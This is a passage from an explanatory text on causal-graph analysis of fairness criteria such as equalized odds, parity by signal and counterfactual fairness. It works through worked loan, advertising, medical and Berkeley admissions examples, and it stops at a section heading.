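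## Testing the criterion against a causal graph

Because equalized odds is oblivious, it does not depend on how the features in an applicant's file came to be related to the group and the outcome. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) examine those relationships in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* and conclude that equalized odds is unhelpful for most predictions of practical interest.

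### Reading independence from a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. A variable's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it, and its *descendants* are all the nodes you can reach from it by following arrows forwards. A *path* is any unbroken series of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries information from one end to the other depends on the variables in between, which can play three roles:

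- A *confounder* causes the variables on both sides of it (V₁ ← V₂ → V₃). The late train that delayed both Ana and Ben is a confounder. Their lateness is related until you know how late the train was.
- A *mediator* passes an effect along (V₁ → V₂ → V₃). Losing a job leads to missed payments, which lower a credit score. If the job loss affects the score in no other way, it tells you nothing more about the score once you know about the missed payments.
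- A *collider* is an effect of the variables on both sides of it (V₁ → V₂ ← V₃). Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a high income or a large deposit, and the two are unrelated among applicants. They are related among approved applicants, because anyone approved with a low income must have a large deposit.

Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases where it has the same value. This blocks a path at a confounder or mediator but opens it at a collider, which otherwise blocks the path. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider also opens the path, because the descendant carries some information about the collider.

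Two variables are *d-separated* given a set of others if conditioning on that set blocks every path between them. If each variable in the graph depends directly only on its parents (the *Markov condition*), d-separated variables are independent given that set.

The reverse does not always hold, because the effects along two open paths can cancel out. Suppose one extra unit of V₁ adds 3 to V₂ and 2 to V₃, and V₄ equals 3 × V₃ − 2 × V₂ plus noise. The two routes from V₁ to V₄ contribute +6 and −6, so V₁ and V₄ are independent although two open paths join them. A distribution is *faithful* to its graph if every conditional independence in the data is implied by a d-separation in the graph (*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, 2026). Exact cancellation is unusual unless someone arranges it.

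We can use these rules to test for equalized odds by adding the prediction to the graph as a child of the features the model uses, conditioning on the outcome Y, and looking for an open path from the group A to the prediction. If no path is open, equalized odds holds for any probabilities that fit the graph, and if one is open and the distribution is faithful to the graph, equalized odds fails. *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (2020) lists the arrangements that pass, in which Y is the middle of a chain or a common cause of the group and the prediction. In lending, the relevant arrangement is A → Y → prediction, because repaying a loan can't affect a person's race.

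### The loan graph

Baer and colleagues apply the test to a loan decision with three features:

race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

race → hair colour

Hair colour has no effect on repayment and is related to it only through race, so using it amounts to using a noisy version of race. Credit rating depends on race but also affects repayment. The interest rate affects repayment and, in this graph, is unrelated to race. A useful fairness criterion might forbid hair colour and allow the interest rate, while the credit rating is debatable.

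| Feature used | Path from race to the prediction | Without conditioning | Given repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | race → hair colour → prediction | open | open |
| Credit rating | race → rating → prediction | open | open |
| Interest rate | race → rating → repayment ← interest rate → prediction | blocked | open |

All three predictions fail equalized odds. Even the interest rate fails, because repayment is a collider on its path and conditioning on repayment opens the path. A prediction based on the interest rate alone does satisfy demographic parity. (Readers who check the paper should note that it once calls the interest rate hair colour by mistake.)

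A yes/no example shows how large the gaps can be. Suppose high-rated people repay 80% of the time and low-rated people 30%, in both groups. In group 0, 70% of applicants are high-rated, compared with 30% in group 1. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a bank that approves the high-rated gets these results:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated (approved): repay / default | 560 / 140 | 240 / 60 |
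| Low-rated (rejected): repay / default | 90 / 210 | 210 / 490 |
| TPR | 86% | 53% |
| FPR | 40% | 11% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The bank treats everyone with the same rating alike, and race doesn't help predict repayment once the rating is known. The groups' TPRs still differ by 33 points and their FPRs by 29, again because of infra-marginality. Post-processing can equalize the rates at a TPR of 63% and an FPR of 29%. The bank would then randomly reject 27% of group 0's high-rated applicants and approve 21% of group 1's low-rated applicants, raising errors from 500 to 671.

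To see the collider's effect, suppose the bank offers half of each group a low interest rate and half a high one, regardless of rating. High-rated people repay 90% of the time at the low rate and 70% at the high rate, and low-rated people repay 50% and 10% of the time. These average to the same 80% and 30%. If the bank approves only the low-rate applications, it approves exactly half of each group, but the TPR is 60% in group 0 and 69% in group 1, and the FPR is 31% and 35%. More of group 1's repayers are low-rated people, who seldom repay at the high rate, so a larger share of its repayers had the low rate.

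These gaps are much smaller than those from the credit rating and would fall within a tolerance of 10 points. The graph shows only whether a gap exists, so the bank still needs to measure its size.

### Forcing the paths to cancel

If the distribution is faithful, no predictor based only on these three features can satisfy equalized odds. To satisfy it, the prediction must also depend directly on race, so that the two routes from race to the prediction cancel. Post-processing with group-specific probabilities does this for yes/no decisions. Baer and colleagues work out the equivalent for a numerical outcome, such as the amount an applicant pays back.

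Let X be the credit rating and Y the outcome, both on a scale where 0 is average. In each group, Y equals X plus random noise with variance 1. Ratings in group 0 have mean 1 and variance 1, and ratings in group 1 have mean −1 and variance 4. The best prediction of Y is X in both groups.

Equalized odds requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. Ratings don't meet this condition, because the average rating among people in a group who share the outcome y is

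(1 − ρ) × group mean + ρ × y, where ρ = rating variance ÷ (rating variance + noise variance).

This makes ρ 0.5 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, so the averages are 0.5 + 0.5y and −0.2 + 0.8y. The repair undoes each group's formula by subtracting the constant and dividing by ρ:

score in group 0 = (X − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2X − 1

score in group 1 = (X + 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 1.25X + 0.25

The average score among people with outcome y is now y in both groups. But scores spread around that average with variance 1/ρ, which is 2 in group 0 and 1.25 in group 1. To equalize the spreads, the bank has to add random noise with variance 0.75 to every score in group 1. (For slopes other than 1, the paper's formula for the variance of the rating given the outcome lacks a factor of 1/β², where β is the slope.)

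Two applicants with a rating of 0, one from each group, have the same expected outcome, 0, but the applicant from group 0 gets a score of −1 and the applicant from group 1 gets 0.25 plus noise. Baer and colleagues liken the noise to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps talented people to make everyone equal.

The repair also doubles the mean squared error, from 1 to 2. Equalized odds does not require an error this large, although the paper calls the repaired score the optimal linear prediction. Multiplying every score by the same number preserves equalized odds. If the groups are of equal size, multiplying by 0.69 reduces the error to 1.38. The two applicants would then score −0.69 and 0.17 (plus noise), so the objection about treating them differently still stands.

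### A graph that suits equalized odds

Baer and colleagues also give a case where the criterion works well, adapted from the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. A company wants to show an advertisement for a programming job to people who are likely to be programmers. It knows whether each person has visited stackexchange.com, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers, and pinterest.com, an image-sharing site:

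gender → programmer → visits Stack Exchange

gender → visits Pinterest

Here Y is whether the person is a programmer. Conditioning on Y blocks the only path from gender to Stack Exchange visits, so a prediction based on those visits satisfies equalized odds. A prediction based on Pinterest visits fails, because the path from gender to Pinterest visits does not go through Y. Equalized odds therefore allows the feature that reflects occupation and rules out the one that only stands in for gender, while demographic parity would rule out both.

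Equalized odds does not test whether the arrow from gender to occupation reflects discrimination, however. If discrimination keeps women out of programming, targeting an advertisement at programmers satisfies the criterion, even though the audience includes fewer women because of that discrimination. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) objects to equalized odds on this ground, arguing that equal error rates reproduce existing biases.

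The good result also depends on observing occupation. A company is more likely to record whether people click on the advertisement. If Y is clicks, occupation is an unobserved cause of both Y and Stack Exchange visits, so Y no longer blocks the path from gender to the visits. Suppose 20% of men and 5% of women are programmers, 60% of programmers and 5% of other people visit Stack Exchange, and 30% of programmers and 2% of other people click. The company shows the advertisement to everyone who has visited the site.

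| Outcome used | TPR, men / women | FPR, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Is a programmer | 60% / 60% | 5% / 5% |
| Clicks on the advertisement | 48% / 29% | 13% / 7% |

The rule is the same in both rows. Women who click are less likely to be programmers than men who click, so a smaller share of them have visited the site.

### The conflict with calibration as a graph

Baer and colleagues also use a graph to explain why equal error rates conflict with calibrated scores, following an argument in the same textbook. The graph is undirected, and a missing line between two variables means they are independent given the rest. Its three nodes are A, Y and R, where R is the prediction or score. Separation, the general form of equalized odds, requires R to be independent of A given Y, which removes the line between A and R. Sufficiency, the general form of calibration by group, requires Y to be independent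 of A given R, which removes the line between A and Y. With neither line left, A is independent of both R and Y, so the base rates must be equal across groups.

The same steps in probabilities show where the exception for perfect prediction comes from. Under separation, the score r gives no further information about a person's group once the outcome y is known, so the probability of belonging to group 1 given both r and y depends only on y. Sufficiency reverses the roles of r and y, so the same probability depends only on r. If every combination of r and y can occur, both conditions can hold only if the probability is the same for all r and y, which means that the group is independent of the outcome. A perfect predictor is an exception because a prediction of 1 never occurs with an outcome of 0.

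This proof doesn't require yes/no outcomes, unlike the algebra with TPR, FPR and precision, so it also covers outcomes such as amounts repaid. Baer and colleagues don't see the conflict as a choice between two reasonable values, because they think the outcome is the wrong variable to condition on.

### The signal as the ideal predictor

Hardt and colleagues argued for equalized odds partly because a perfect predictor satisfies it. Baer and colleagues reply that no perfect predictor is available. They divide the outcome into a *signal*, the part that the features determine, and random noise unrelated to the features. For a yes/no outcome such as repayment, the signal is its probability given everything in the file. In the credit-rating example, the signal is 80% for high-rated people and 30% for low-rated people, and nothing in the file shows which high-rated people will default. The signal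 is therefore the best predictor anyone can build, and it fails equalized odds.

They make the same argument for any graph in which the group affects the features and the features affect the outcome. They consider this the usual case, because most predictions concern the future and causes come before their effects. In such a graph, the outcome mixes the signal with noise, so conditioning on it cannot fully block the path from the group through the features to the prediction.

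This shows that the success of a perfect predictor is weak evidence about imperfect ones. But the size of the problem depends on the noise. If high-rated people repaid 95% of the time and low-rated people 5%, the same rule would have a TPR of 98% in group 0 and 89% in group 1, and an FPR of 11% and 2%. The gaps shrink from 33 and 29 points to 9 each. This fits Hardt and colleagues' weaker claim that the criterion is easier to achieve with a more accurate predictor.

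### Parity by signal

Baer and colleagues propose conditioning on the signal instead of the outcome. A prediction satisfies *parity by signal* if it is independent of the group given the signal:

R ⊥ A | θ, where θ is the signal.

People with the same expected outcome must therefore have the same chance of each prediction, whatever their group. Approving everyone with a high rating meets this requirement, as does the original rating in the numerical example, but the repaired scores do not. Baer and colleagues relate the requirement to individual fairness, using the signal to measure how similar two people are.

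They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is that the signal is generally unknown. A bank has only estimates of it, and an estimate that is too low for one group would make an unfair rule look fair. They suggest *parity by S*, which replaces the signal with another prediction, S, that the auditor believes is more accurate than R. For example, an auditor could fit a model whose coefficients differ by group and test whether it predicts significantly better than the bank's model, which uses the same coefficients for everyone. They also interpret an existing test of police searches this way. It estimates the probability that each person is carrying contraband, then checks whether officers require a lower probability to search people of some races than others.

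A more basic difficulty is that the signal depends on which features the bank has collected. As with calibration, a bank that knows only each applicant's group can pass the test. In the credit-rating example, the signal is then the group's base rate, 65% or 45%, and approving anyone above 50% accepts all of group 0 and rejects all of group 1. This rule passes because everyone with the same signal belongs to the same group, so there is no one in the other group to compare them with, but it fails equalized odds.

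### Who bears the uncertainty

That example supports the main reply to Baer and colleagues, which is Hardt and colleagues' argument that the lender should bear the cost of poor prediction. The noise in a graph includes everything the lender didn't measure, some of which a better application form might capture.

Suppose the bank obtains bank-account records and finds that in each group, a third of low-rated people have an 80% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance. The average is still 30%. The bank now approves everyone with an 80% chance.

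| | Group 0, before | Group 0, after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 86% | 98% | 53% | 95% |
| FPR | 40% | 46% | 11% | 19% |
| Errors | 230 | 170 | 270 | 130 |

After the bank collects the records, the TPR gap falls from 33 points to 4. Before that, the bank was turning away 210 repayers in group 1, and the equalized odds test would have drawn attention to them. Parity by signal holds before and after, so an auditor who tested only for parity by signal would have no reason to ask for the records.

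The reply is much weaker where the remaining noise is unpredictable. With the new records, the FPR gap is still 26 points because of infra-marginality: group 1 has far more applicants who almost certainly won't repay and whom the bank easily rejects. A gap in error rates is therefore a good reason to look for better features, but if that search fails, the graph gives no reason to equalize the rates.

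### How often the outcome comes first

Baer and colleagues doubt that features are often effects of the outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook that inspired their programmer example, distinguishes predicting the future, such as whether an applicant will repay, from guessing about something that has already happened, such as whether transactions were fraudulent. In the second kind of task, the outcome can affect the features the model uses. In medical diagnosis, for example, a disease often causes the symptoms and scan findings used to detect it.

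Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, make a case for equalized odds in this setting, using the example of detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. They assume that sex and pneumonia both affect the image, that neither causes the other, and that a model can separate the signs of pneumonia from the signs of sex. A model that uses only the signs of pneumonia satisfies equalized odds, because conditioning on pneumonia blocks every path from sex to those signs. If one sex has more pneumonia in the training data, the most accurate model for that data also uses signs of sex, so it generally violates equalized odds.

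They argue that equalized odds then has a benefit unrelated to fairness. If a model satisfies it, the model's average error doesn't change when the link between sex and pneumonia does, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same. To test this, they selected X-rays so that about 79% of the women's and about 5% of the men's showed pneumonia. An ordinary neural network did best on data similar to the training set, but quickly got worse as the link weakened and reversed. A network they trained to ignore sex on reweighted data did worse on similar data, but better on the data that differed most from the training set.

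The assumptions can fail even in medical diagnosis. Makar and D'Amour mention electrocardiograms, where heart conditions look very different in children and adults. Age then affects the recording through a path that conditioning on the diagnosis doesn't block.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider six kinds of causal graph, three in which the features cause the outcome and three in which the outcome causes the features. For each graph, they consider the best possible score with and without group membership as an input. Only one of the 12 combinations guarantees equalized odds. In that case, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The outcome is more common in one group but produces the same features in both, and the score does not use group membership.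 Adding group membership would make the score more accurate but break equalized odds, because the same symptoms would get a higher score in the group with more disease.

This supports Baer and colleagues' view that a good model will usually have unequal error rates. Pfohl and colleagues suggest keeping the comparison of error rates and adding a controlled one, in which the auditor reweights the data so that the groups have the same distribution of a chosen variable, then compares the rates again. In the credit-rating example, giving group 1 the same share of high-rated people as group 0 raises its TPR from 53% to 86% and its FPR from 11% to 40%. These rates exactly match group 0's, so the difference in ratings explains the whole gap.

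In census data, they found that features explained more of the racial differences in performance for a model predicting income than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance. However, a very poor model that ignores group membership can also pass the controlled comparison, so the comparison can't replace a search for better features. It also doesn't test whether the rating itself is sound.

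A prediction based on features that come before the outcome can still satisfy equalized odds if the group has no effect on the outcome. Baer and colleagues describe a variant of the loan graph in which the credit rating combines an applicant's true reliability with a racial bias, and only reliability affects repayment. If the bank can subtract the bias, its prediction is unrelated to race, both overall and among applicants with the same repayment outcome, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds with no loss of accuracy.

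### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. In symbols, f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)), where f is the model and X(a) is the features the person would have had in group a. A counterfactually fair model can use only the parts of the file that race does not affect, so it may have to ignore the credit rating as well as race itself.

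Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out when this standard matches one of the group criteria. They ask whether conditioning on the outcome blocks the paths between the group and the features it does not affect. The answer depends on why the group and the outcome are related in the data:

| Why group and outcome are related in the data | Criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
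|---|---|
| The group affects how the outcome is recorded | Demographic parity |
| The group and the outcome both affect who is in the data | Equalized odds |
| The group and the features both affect who is in the data | Calibration |

The middle row is the important one here. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 applicants repay in both groups, but the bank has lost the records of half of group 1's repayers at random. Repayment now looks less common in group 1, at 43% instead of 60%. The path is

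feature → repayment → in the records ← group.

"In the records" is a collider. The bank uses only the records it has, so it conditions on this collider and opens the path. Conditioning on repayment blocks the path again. A rule that uses such a feature to approve 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters will therefore have the same TPR and FPR in both groups' records. Its approval rates (54% and 47%) and precision (78% and 64%) will differ between the groups, although the rule treats them identically. So equalized odds can be the right test even when the features cause the outcome.

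Anthis and Veitch tested this on census income data with a simulated protected attribute, removing some people to create this kind of selection. Their counterfactually fair model had an equalized odds gap of 0.2 points. The gap was 9 points when they distorted the recorded outcome instead, and 8 points when selection depended on the features. In the case that matches equalized odds, the model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% versus 87.7%) but more accurate on the original, unbiased data (86.6% versus 85.7%).

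The result requires a faithful distribution, a group that nothing else in the graph causes, and a "purely spurious" relationship between group and outcome. The last condition means that once the group is known, only the features it does not affect help to predict the outcome. The loan graph violates it because race affects the credit rating, which affects repayment.

In that graph, the interest rate is the only one of the three features that race does not affect. Approving only the low-rate applications is therefore counterfactually fair, but it has TPRs of 60% and 69%, and its precision is 78% in group 0 and 62% in group 1. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) argues that in some realistic circumstances, every counterfactually fair algorithm violates both equalized odds and equal precision.

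Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, warns against treating a match between counterfactual fairness and a statistical criterion as a general equivalence. A bank could subtract each racial group's average from its credit ratings and divide by the group's standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve in each group, the adjusted ratings satisfy demographic parity. Whether they are counterfactually fair depends on whether each person would keep the same relative position if their race were different. Nobody observes both of a person's possible ratings, so even an experiment could not settle the question. Silva disputes a claimed equivalence with demographic parity, but a bank that relies on a match with equalized odds also needs causal assumptions that its data cannot confirm.

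Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that the counterfactual can be ambiguous. They ask what it would mean for Bob, a Black defendant, to have been white. He might have been born to different parents who were white, or his own parents might have been white, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. Each version gives Bob a different file, so a model could be counterfactually fair under one version and unfair under another.

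## Different causes behind the same error rates

Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender that lowers applicants' scores because of their race and one that looks only at income can produce identical tables of outcomes, groups and predictions. An auditor who distrusts causal assumptions and relies on the table alone therefore has no way to tell the two lenders apart, because every oblivious test uses only that table.

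### Two scenarios with one table

In the record scenario (scenario I in the paper), race affects the outcome and the outcome affects a feature:

race → outcome → payment record

race → languages spoken at home

The arrow from outcome to record makes most sense if the outcome is already settled, such as whether the applicant is a reliable payer. In the income scenario (scenario II), the feature comes first:

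race → income → outcome

Hardt and colleagues code the groups and the outcomes as 1 and −1, and put half of all applicants in each group.

In the record scenario, the outcome is 1 (repays) for 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1. The exact figure for group 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻²). The record equals the outcome plus bell-curve noise with variance 1. Before the bank sees the record, the odds of repayment are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in group 1 and the reverse in group −1. A record of x multiplies the odds by e²ˣ. With A for the group, the combined odds are e to the power 2 × (A + record), so the best possible score is

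best score = A + record.

Without the equalized odds constraint, the best score adds a point for everyone in group 1 and subtracts a point for everyone in group −1. It could use languages spoken at home instead of group membership if they revealed the group. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is the record alone, because the only path from race to the record goes through the outcome.

In the income scenario, the odds of repayment are e^(2 × income) in both groups. Incomes are centred on 2 for 88% of group 1 and on −2 for 88% of group −1. For the rest of each group, they are centred on 0. The noise around each centre again has variance 1. The best score is now income, which doesn't use race. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank has to use income − A.

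The two scenarios match for these reasons:

- The best score has the same distribution within each group. In the record scenario, group 1's repayers (88%) average 1 + 1 = 2 and its defaulters average 1 − 1 = 0, which are the centres of group 1's incomes.
- At any best score r, the odds of repayment are e²ʳ in both scenarios, and knowing the group adds nothing.
- The equalized odds score is the best score minus A in both.

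Together these facts determine the joint distribution of the group, the outcome and both scores. An auditor would therefore calculate the same rates for either lender:

| Approve if | TPR, group 1 / group −1 | FPR, group 1 / group −1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score is above 0 | 98% / 50% | 50% / 2% | 8% |
| Equalized odds score is above 0 | 84% / 84% | 16% / 16% | 16% |

Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a best score of 0.5 and a 73% chance of repaying. In the record scenario, the applicant from group −1 has a record of 1.5 and the applicant from group 1 has a record of −0.5, so the best score cancels out the group −1 applicant's much better record because of race. In the income scenario, both have the same income, but the equalized odds score is 1.5 for one and −0.5 for the other.

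### What the proof counts against

The match doesn't depend on these numbers. The group never helps predict the outcome once the best possible score is known, so for any version of the record scenario, we can construct a matching income scenario in which income takes the values of the best score. We can't always do the reverse, because in the record scenario the groups' ROC curves for the best score always coincide. If the curves differ, as they do for American credit scores, the record scenario cannot be the explanation, assuming the score is close to the best possible. So some tables are ambiguous, but for others an auditor can rule out some explanations.

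The same limit applies to demographic parity and calibration. The best score satisfies calibration in both scenarios, including the one where it profiles people by race. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a sign that a score has extracted all the predictive value of the protected attribute, not as protection against discrimination. The best score violates equalized odds in both scenarios, including the one where it uses only income. Anyone who considers profiling unfair but the use of income acceptable will therefore disagree with calibration in the profiling scenario and with equalized odds in the income scenario.

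The income scenario supports the objection that Baer and colleagues raise against equalized odds specifically, using credit ratings, since enforcing the criterion makes the lender treat people with equal incomes differently. Hardt and colleagues call this "predictive affirmative action". They defend it on the grounds that the best score is more strongly correlated with race than repayment is (0.83 versus 0.76 in their construction). That excess correlation comes from imperfect prediction, and the correction makes the lender bear its cost.

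Seeing the features isn't enough to resolve the ambiguity. Hardt and colleagues build a dataset of languages, record and income, in which income is the sum of the other two, and both graphs fit it. An auditor also needs to know what the features mean and which came first.

### Splitting a gap by causal path

If the auditor does have a graph, it can show where a gap in error rates comes from. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, start with an extreme case in which the group, a feature that the group affects and a background trait always take the same value. One model uses only the group, another only the feature, and another only the trait. All three have a false positive gap of 100 points, although the reasons differ:

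- The *direct* path runs straight from the group to the prediction.
- An *indirect* path runs through a feature that the group affects.
- A *spurious* path runs through something that the group does not affect but that is related to it, such as a common cause.

To separate the three, they compare people who share an outcome, such as repayers, in four steps:

1. Take group 0's repayers as they are.
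2. Tell the model that these people belong to group 1, and change nothing else.
3. Also give them the features they would have had if they had belonged to group 1 and still been repayers.
4. Take group 1's repayers as they are.

The change from step 1 to step 2 is the direct part, from 2 to 3 the indirect part, and from 3 to 4 the spurious part. The three parts add up to the whole gap for any model and any graph. Zhang and Bareinboim write the result as

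gap(0→1) = direct(0→1) − indirect(1→0) − spurious(1→0),

with minus signs because they measure the last two parts as changes from group 1 back to group 0.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a clean payment record or was born in the north. Among reliable payers, 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have clean records, because lenders report group 1's late payments more often. 50% of group 0's reliable payers and 20% of group 1's were born in the north. Birthplace and payment record are unrelated among the reliable payers of each group.

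| Step | Calculation | TPR, original rule | TPR after post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Group 0 as it is | 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 | 90% | 68% |
| 2. Model reads "group 1" | 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Records change too | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 4. Group 1 as it is | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 | 68% | 68% |

Under the original rule, the gap is −22 points, of which 10 come from the records, 12 from birthplace and none from a direct effect. The bank can close the gap by keeping each of group 0's approvals with probability 0.76 (last column). This adds a direct effect of +22 points, which offsets the other two. A bank that satisfies equal opportunity in this way has made race directly affect the decision, and the usual fairness report would not show it.

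#### What an analyst needs to know

Steps 1, 2 and 4 need no causal assumptions. The bank can rerun its model on group 0's actual files with the group entry changed, so it can always measure the direct part. Step 3 is hypothetical. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the bank can estimate it from ordinary data if it has recorded a set of variables with these properties:

- The set contains every feature the model uses that neither the group nor the outcome affects.
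- It contains nothing on, or further along from, a causal route between the group or outcome and the model's other features.
- Conditioning on it blocks every non-causal path from the group or outcome to those other features.

In the example, birthplace alone is such a set, because the record is an effect of reliability. If the record also caused the outcome, the arrow between them would be a non-causal path from the outcome to the record, and no variable could block it. The loan graph and COMPAS both have this problem, since credit rating affects repayment and prior convictions affect reoffending. The method therefore works least well when features come before the outcome, and Baer and colleagues think most predictions are of this kind.

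#### The experiments

In a simulation with yes/no variables, Zhang and Bareinboim trained one model with no constraint and another constrained to halve the false positive gap. Both were 90.4% accurate, and the gap fell from 47.6 points to 23.8. But the direct part of the gap, which worked against the other two parts, rose from 38.1 points to 62.0. A third model, constrained to halve each part separately, reached the same overall gap with a direct part of 19.1 points and an accuracy of 90.1%.

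They also simulated a model trained for counterfactual fairness, which limits only the combined effect of the direct and indirect paths. The direct effect was −10.2 points and the indirect effect was 9.6, so the two nearly cancelled.

The test on COMPAS data is less persuasive. A model that used prior convictions was 74.6% accurate and had a false positive gap of 7.7 points. An equalized odds constraint cut the gap to 0.5 points and accuracy to 73.7%. Zhang and Bareinboim then left out prior convictions because of the arrow from them to reoffending. Without them, the constrained model still had a direct part of 1.5 points. Training against the direct part reduced it to 0.1 points, with 72.1% accuracy. Since 1.5 points is barely above the 1 point they had chosen to tolerate, the experiment shows that the method runs on real data, but not that it fixes a serious problem there.

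#### Splitting other gaps

Recent work mostly applies the same split to gaps in outcomes or predictions across whole groups. This is easier than splitting error rates because the analyst doesn't have to condition on an outcome that the features may have caused. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026), for instance, separates the part of a disparity that runs through science clubs and completed classes from the part that would remain if students with and without ADHD had the same engagement and background.

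*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) gives figures for deaths in intensive care, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Total gap | Spurious | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Indigenous minus Indigenous patients | −0.4 | 1.8 | −2.7 | 0.5 |
| White minus African-American patients (US) | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 1.0 |

In both comparisons, the indirect path raises the minority patients' death rate relative to the majority's, and the other two lower it. All the parts are statistically significant, but they nearly cancel, so a hospital that looked only at the total would find almost no difference to explain.

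Software now automates such analyses. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) relies on the standard fairness model, a template in which confounders affect both the group and the outcome, and mediators carry some of the group's effect. If the template is right, an analyst can estimate the direct, indirect and spurious parts from observational data without knowing the equations that link the variables. Researchers also use these parts as training targets. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out a causal version of demographic parity, due to Plečko and Bareinboim, that requires each part to be zero, so that opposing parts cannot cancel out.

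### Resolving variables and proxies

Splitting a gap by causal path shows how much each path contributes, but someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla, Hardt and colleagues, 2017) provides vocabulary for that decision.

In 1973, Berkeley's graduate programs admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Women tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to enter, and within departments the admission rates for men and women were close. If we accept sex's effect on department choice as non-discriminatory, department choice is a *resolving variable*. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some chain of arrows in the causal graph leads from the group to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

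Under this sceptical standard, every path is suspect until something resolves it. Kilbertus and colleagues also define a benevolent standard, which allows every path except those through a *proxy*. A proxy is an effect of the group that we think should not influence the decision, such as a name.

The two standards can disagree, for example when a university regards a test score as a resolving variable and socio-economic status as a proxy, and status affects test scores.

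| Path | Sceptical standard | Benevolent standard |
|---|---|---|
| race → test score → admission | allowed | allowed |
| race → status → admission | forbidden | forbidden |
| race → status → test score → admission | allowed | forbidden |

To meet the benevolent standard, the university has to remove the effect of status from the test score. If each step up in status adds 40 points, it can rank applicants by

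test score − 40 × status.

An applicant with 1,200 points and a status of 2 gets an adjusted score of 1,120 and ranks below an applicant with 1,140 points and a status of 0. The university has to collect data on status to cancel its influence. Leaving status out is enough only if status affects none of the other features.

The university also needs the causal effect of status, which an ordinary regression may not give. Suppose one group, coded 1, averages two steps higher in status than the other, coded −1, and scores a further 40 points higher for reasons unrelated to status. If status has a variance of 1 within each group, regressing scores on status gives 50 points per step instead of the true 40, because the estimate includes part of the group difference.

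Unresolved influences are harder to remove. If race affects a feature both through a resolving variable and in some other way, a model can cancel the unresolved influence only if it has race as an input. Otherwise the university has to drop the feature and lose the acceptable influence too. A lender that may not use race in individual decisions has the same problem.

If the outcome is the only resolving variable, the sceptical standard becomes a causal relative of equalized odds, in which race may affect the prediction only through the outcome. It ignores spurious paths, so error rates can still differ. Applying it to Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, with both income and the outcome as resolving variables, separates them:

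| | Record scenario | Income scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | unresolved discrimination | none |
| Equalized odds score | none | unresolved discrimination |

Kilbertus and colleagues use the two scenarios to prove that, in general, no test based only on the joint distribution can detect this difference, even when the auditor sees the features and knows which are resolving. The table also depends on treating income as resolving. Someone who thinks discrimination caused the income gap would call income a proxy, which would change the verdict on the best score in the income scenario. The graph doesn't show which label is right.

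### Unknown graphs and hidden common causes

All these methods begin with a graph, and data alone rarely determine one. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, try to reduce the dependence on a single graph. Their program searches for all the graphs compatible with the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict what is known about the subject. For each remaining graph, the program samples many possible values of the effect. The result is an interval that reflects uncertainty both about the graph and about effects that the data cannot determine.

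Analysis of the COMPAS data revealed a spurious effect that raised African-American defendants' scores and a direct effect that lowered older defendants' scores. The method handles only variables with a limited number of categories. The step that discards graphs also relies on the analyst's judgement, so a mistaken belief about the subject can exclude the true graph.

The usual reading of the Berkeley data assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission. Technical skill might well affect both. The statistician William Kruskal raised this problem in the 1970s, using state of residence as his example. If there is such a hidden cause, comparing men and women within a department is misleading, because department is a collider, affected by both sex and the hidden cause.

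Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, ask what the data can show if such a cause may exist. For each department, they add two figures:

- the share of all men, or of all women if larger, who applied there and got in;
- the share of all men, or of all women if larger, who applied there and did not get in.

If the sum exceeds 100% for any department, sex must have affected admission directly, given their other assumptions. They tested the six largest departments, and the sum never exceeded 100% in a million samples from the estimated distribution. They conclude that fairness cannot be determined from these data, because explanations with and without a direct effect of sex both fit.

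The test was unlikely to settle the matter. A department can fail it only if the percentage of all male applicants who apply there and the percentage of all female applicants who do add up to more than 100%, which is rare when applicants spread over six departments. A university would learn more by recording the likely common causes, such as grades in relevant subjects.

### Whether race can be a cause

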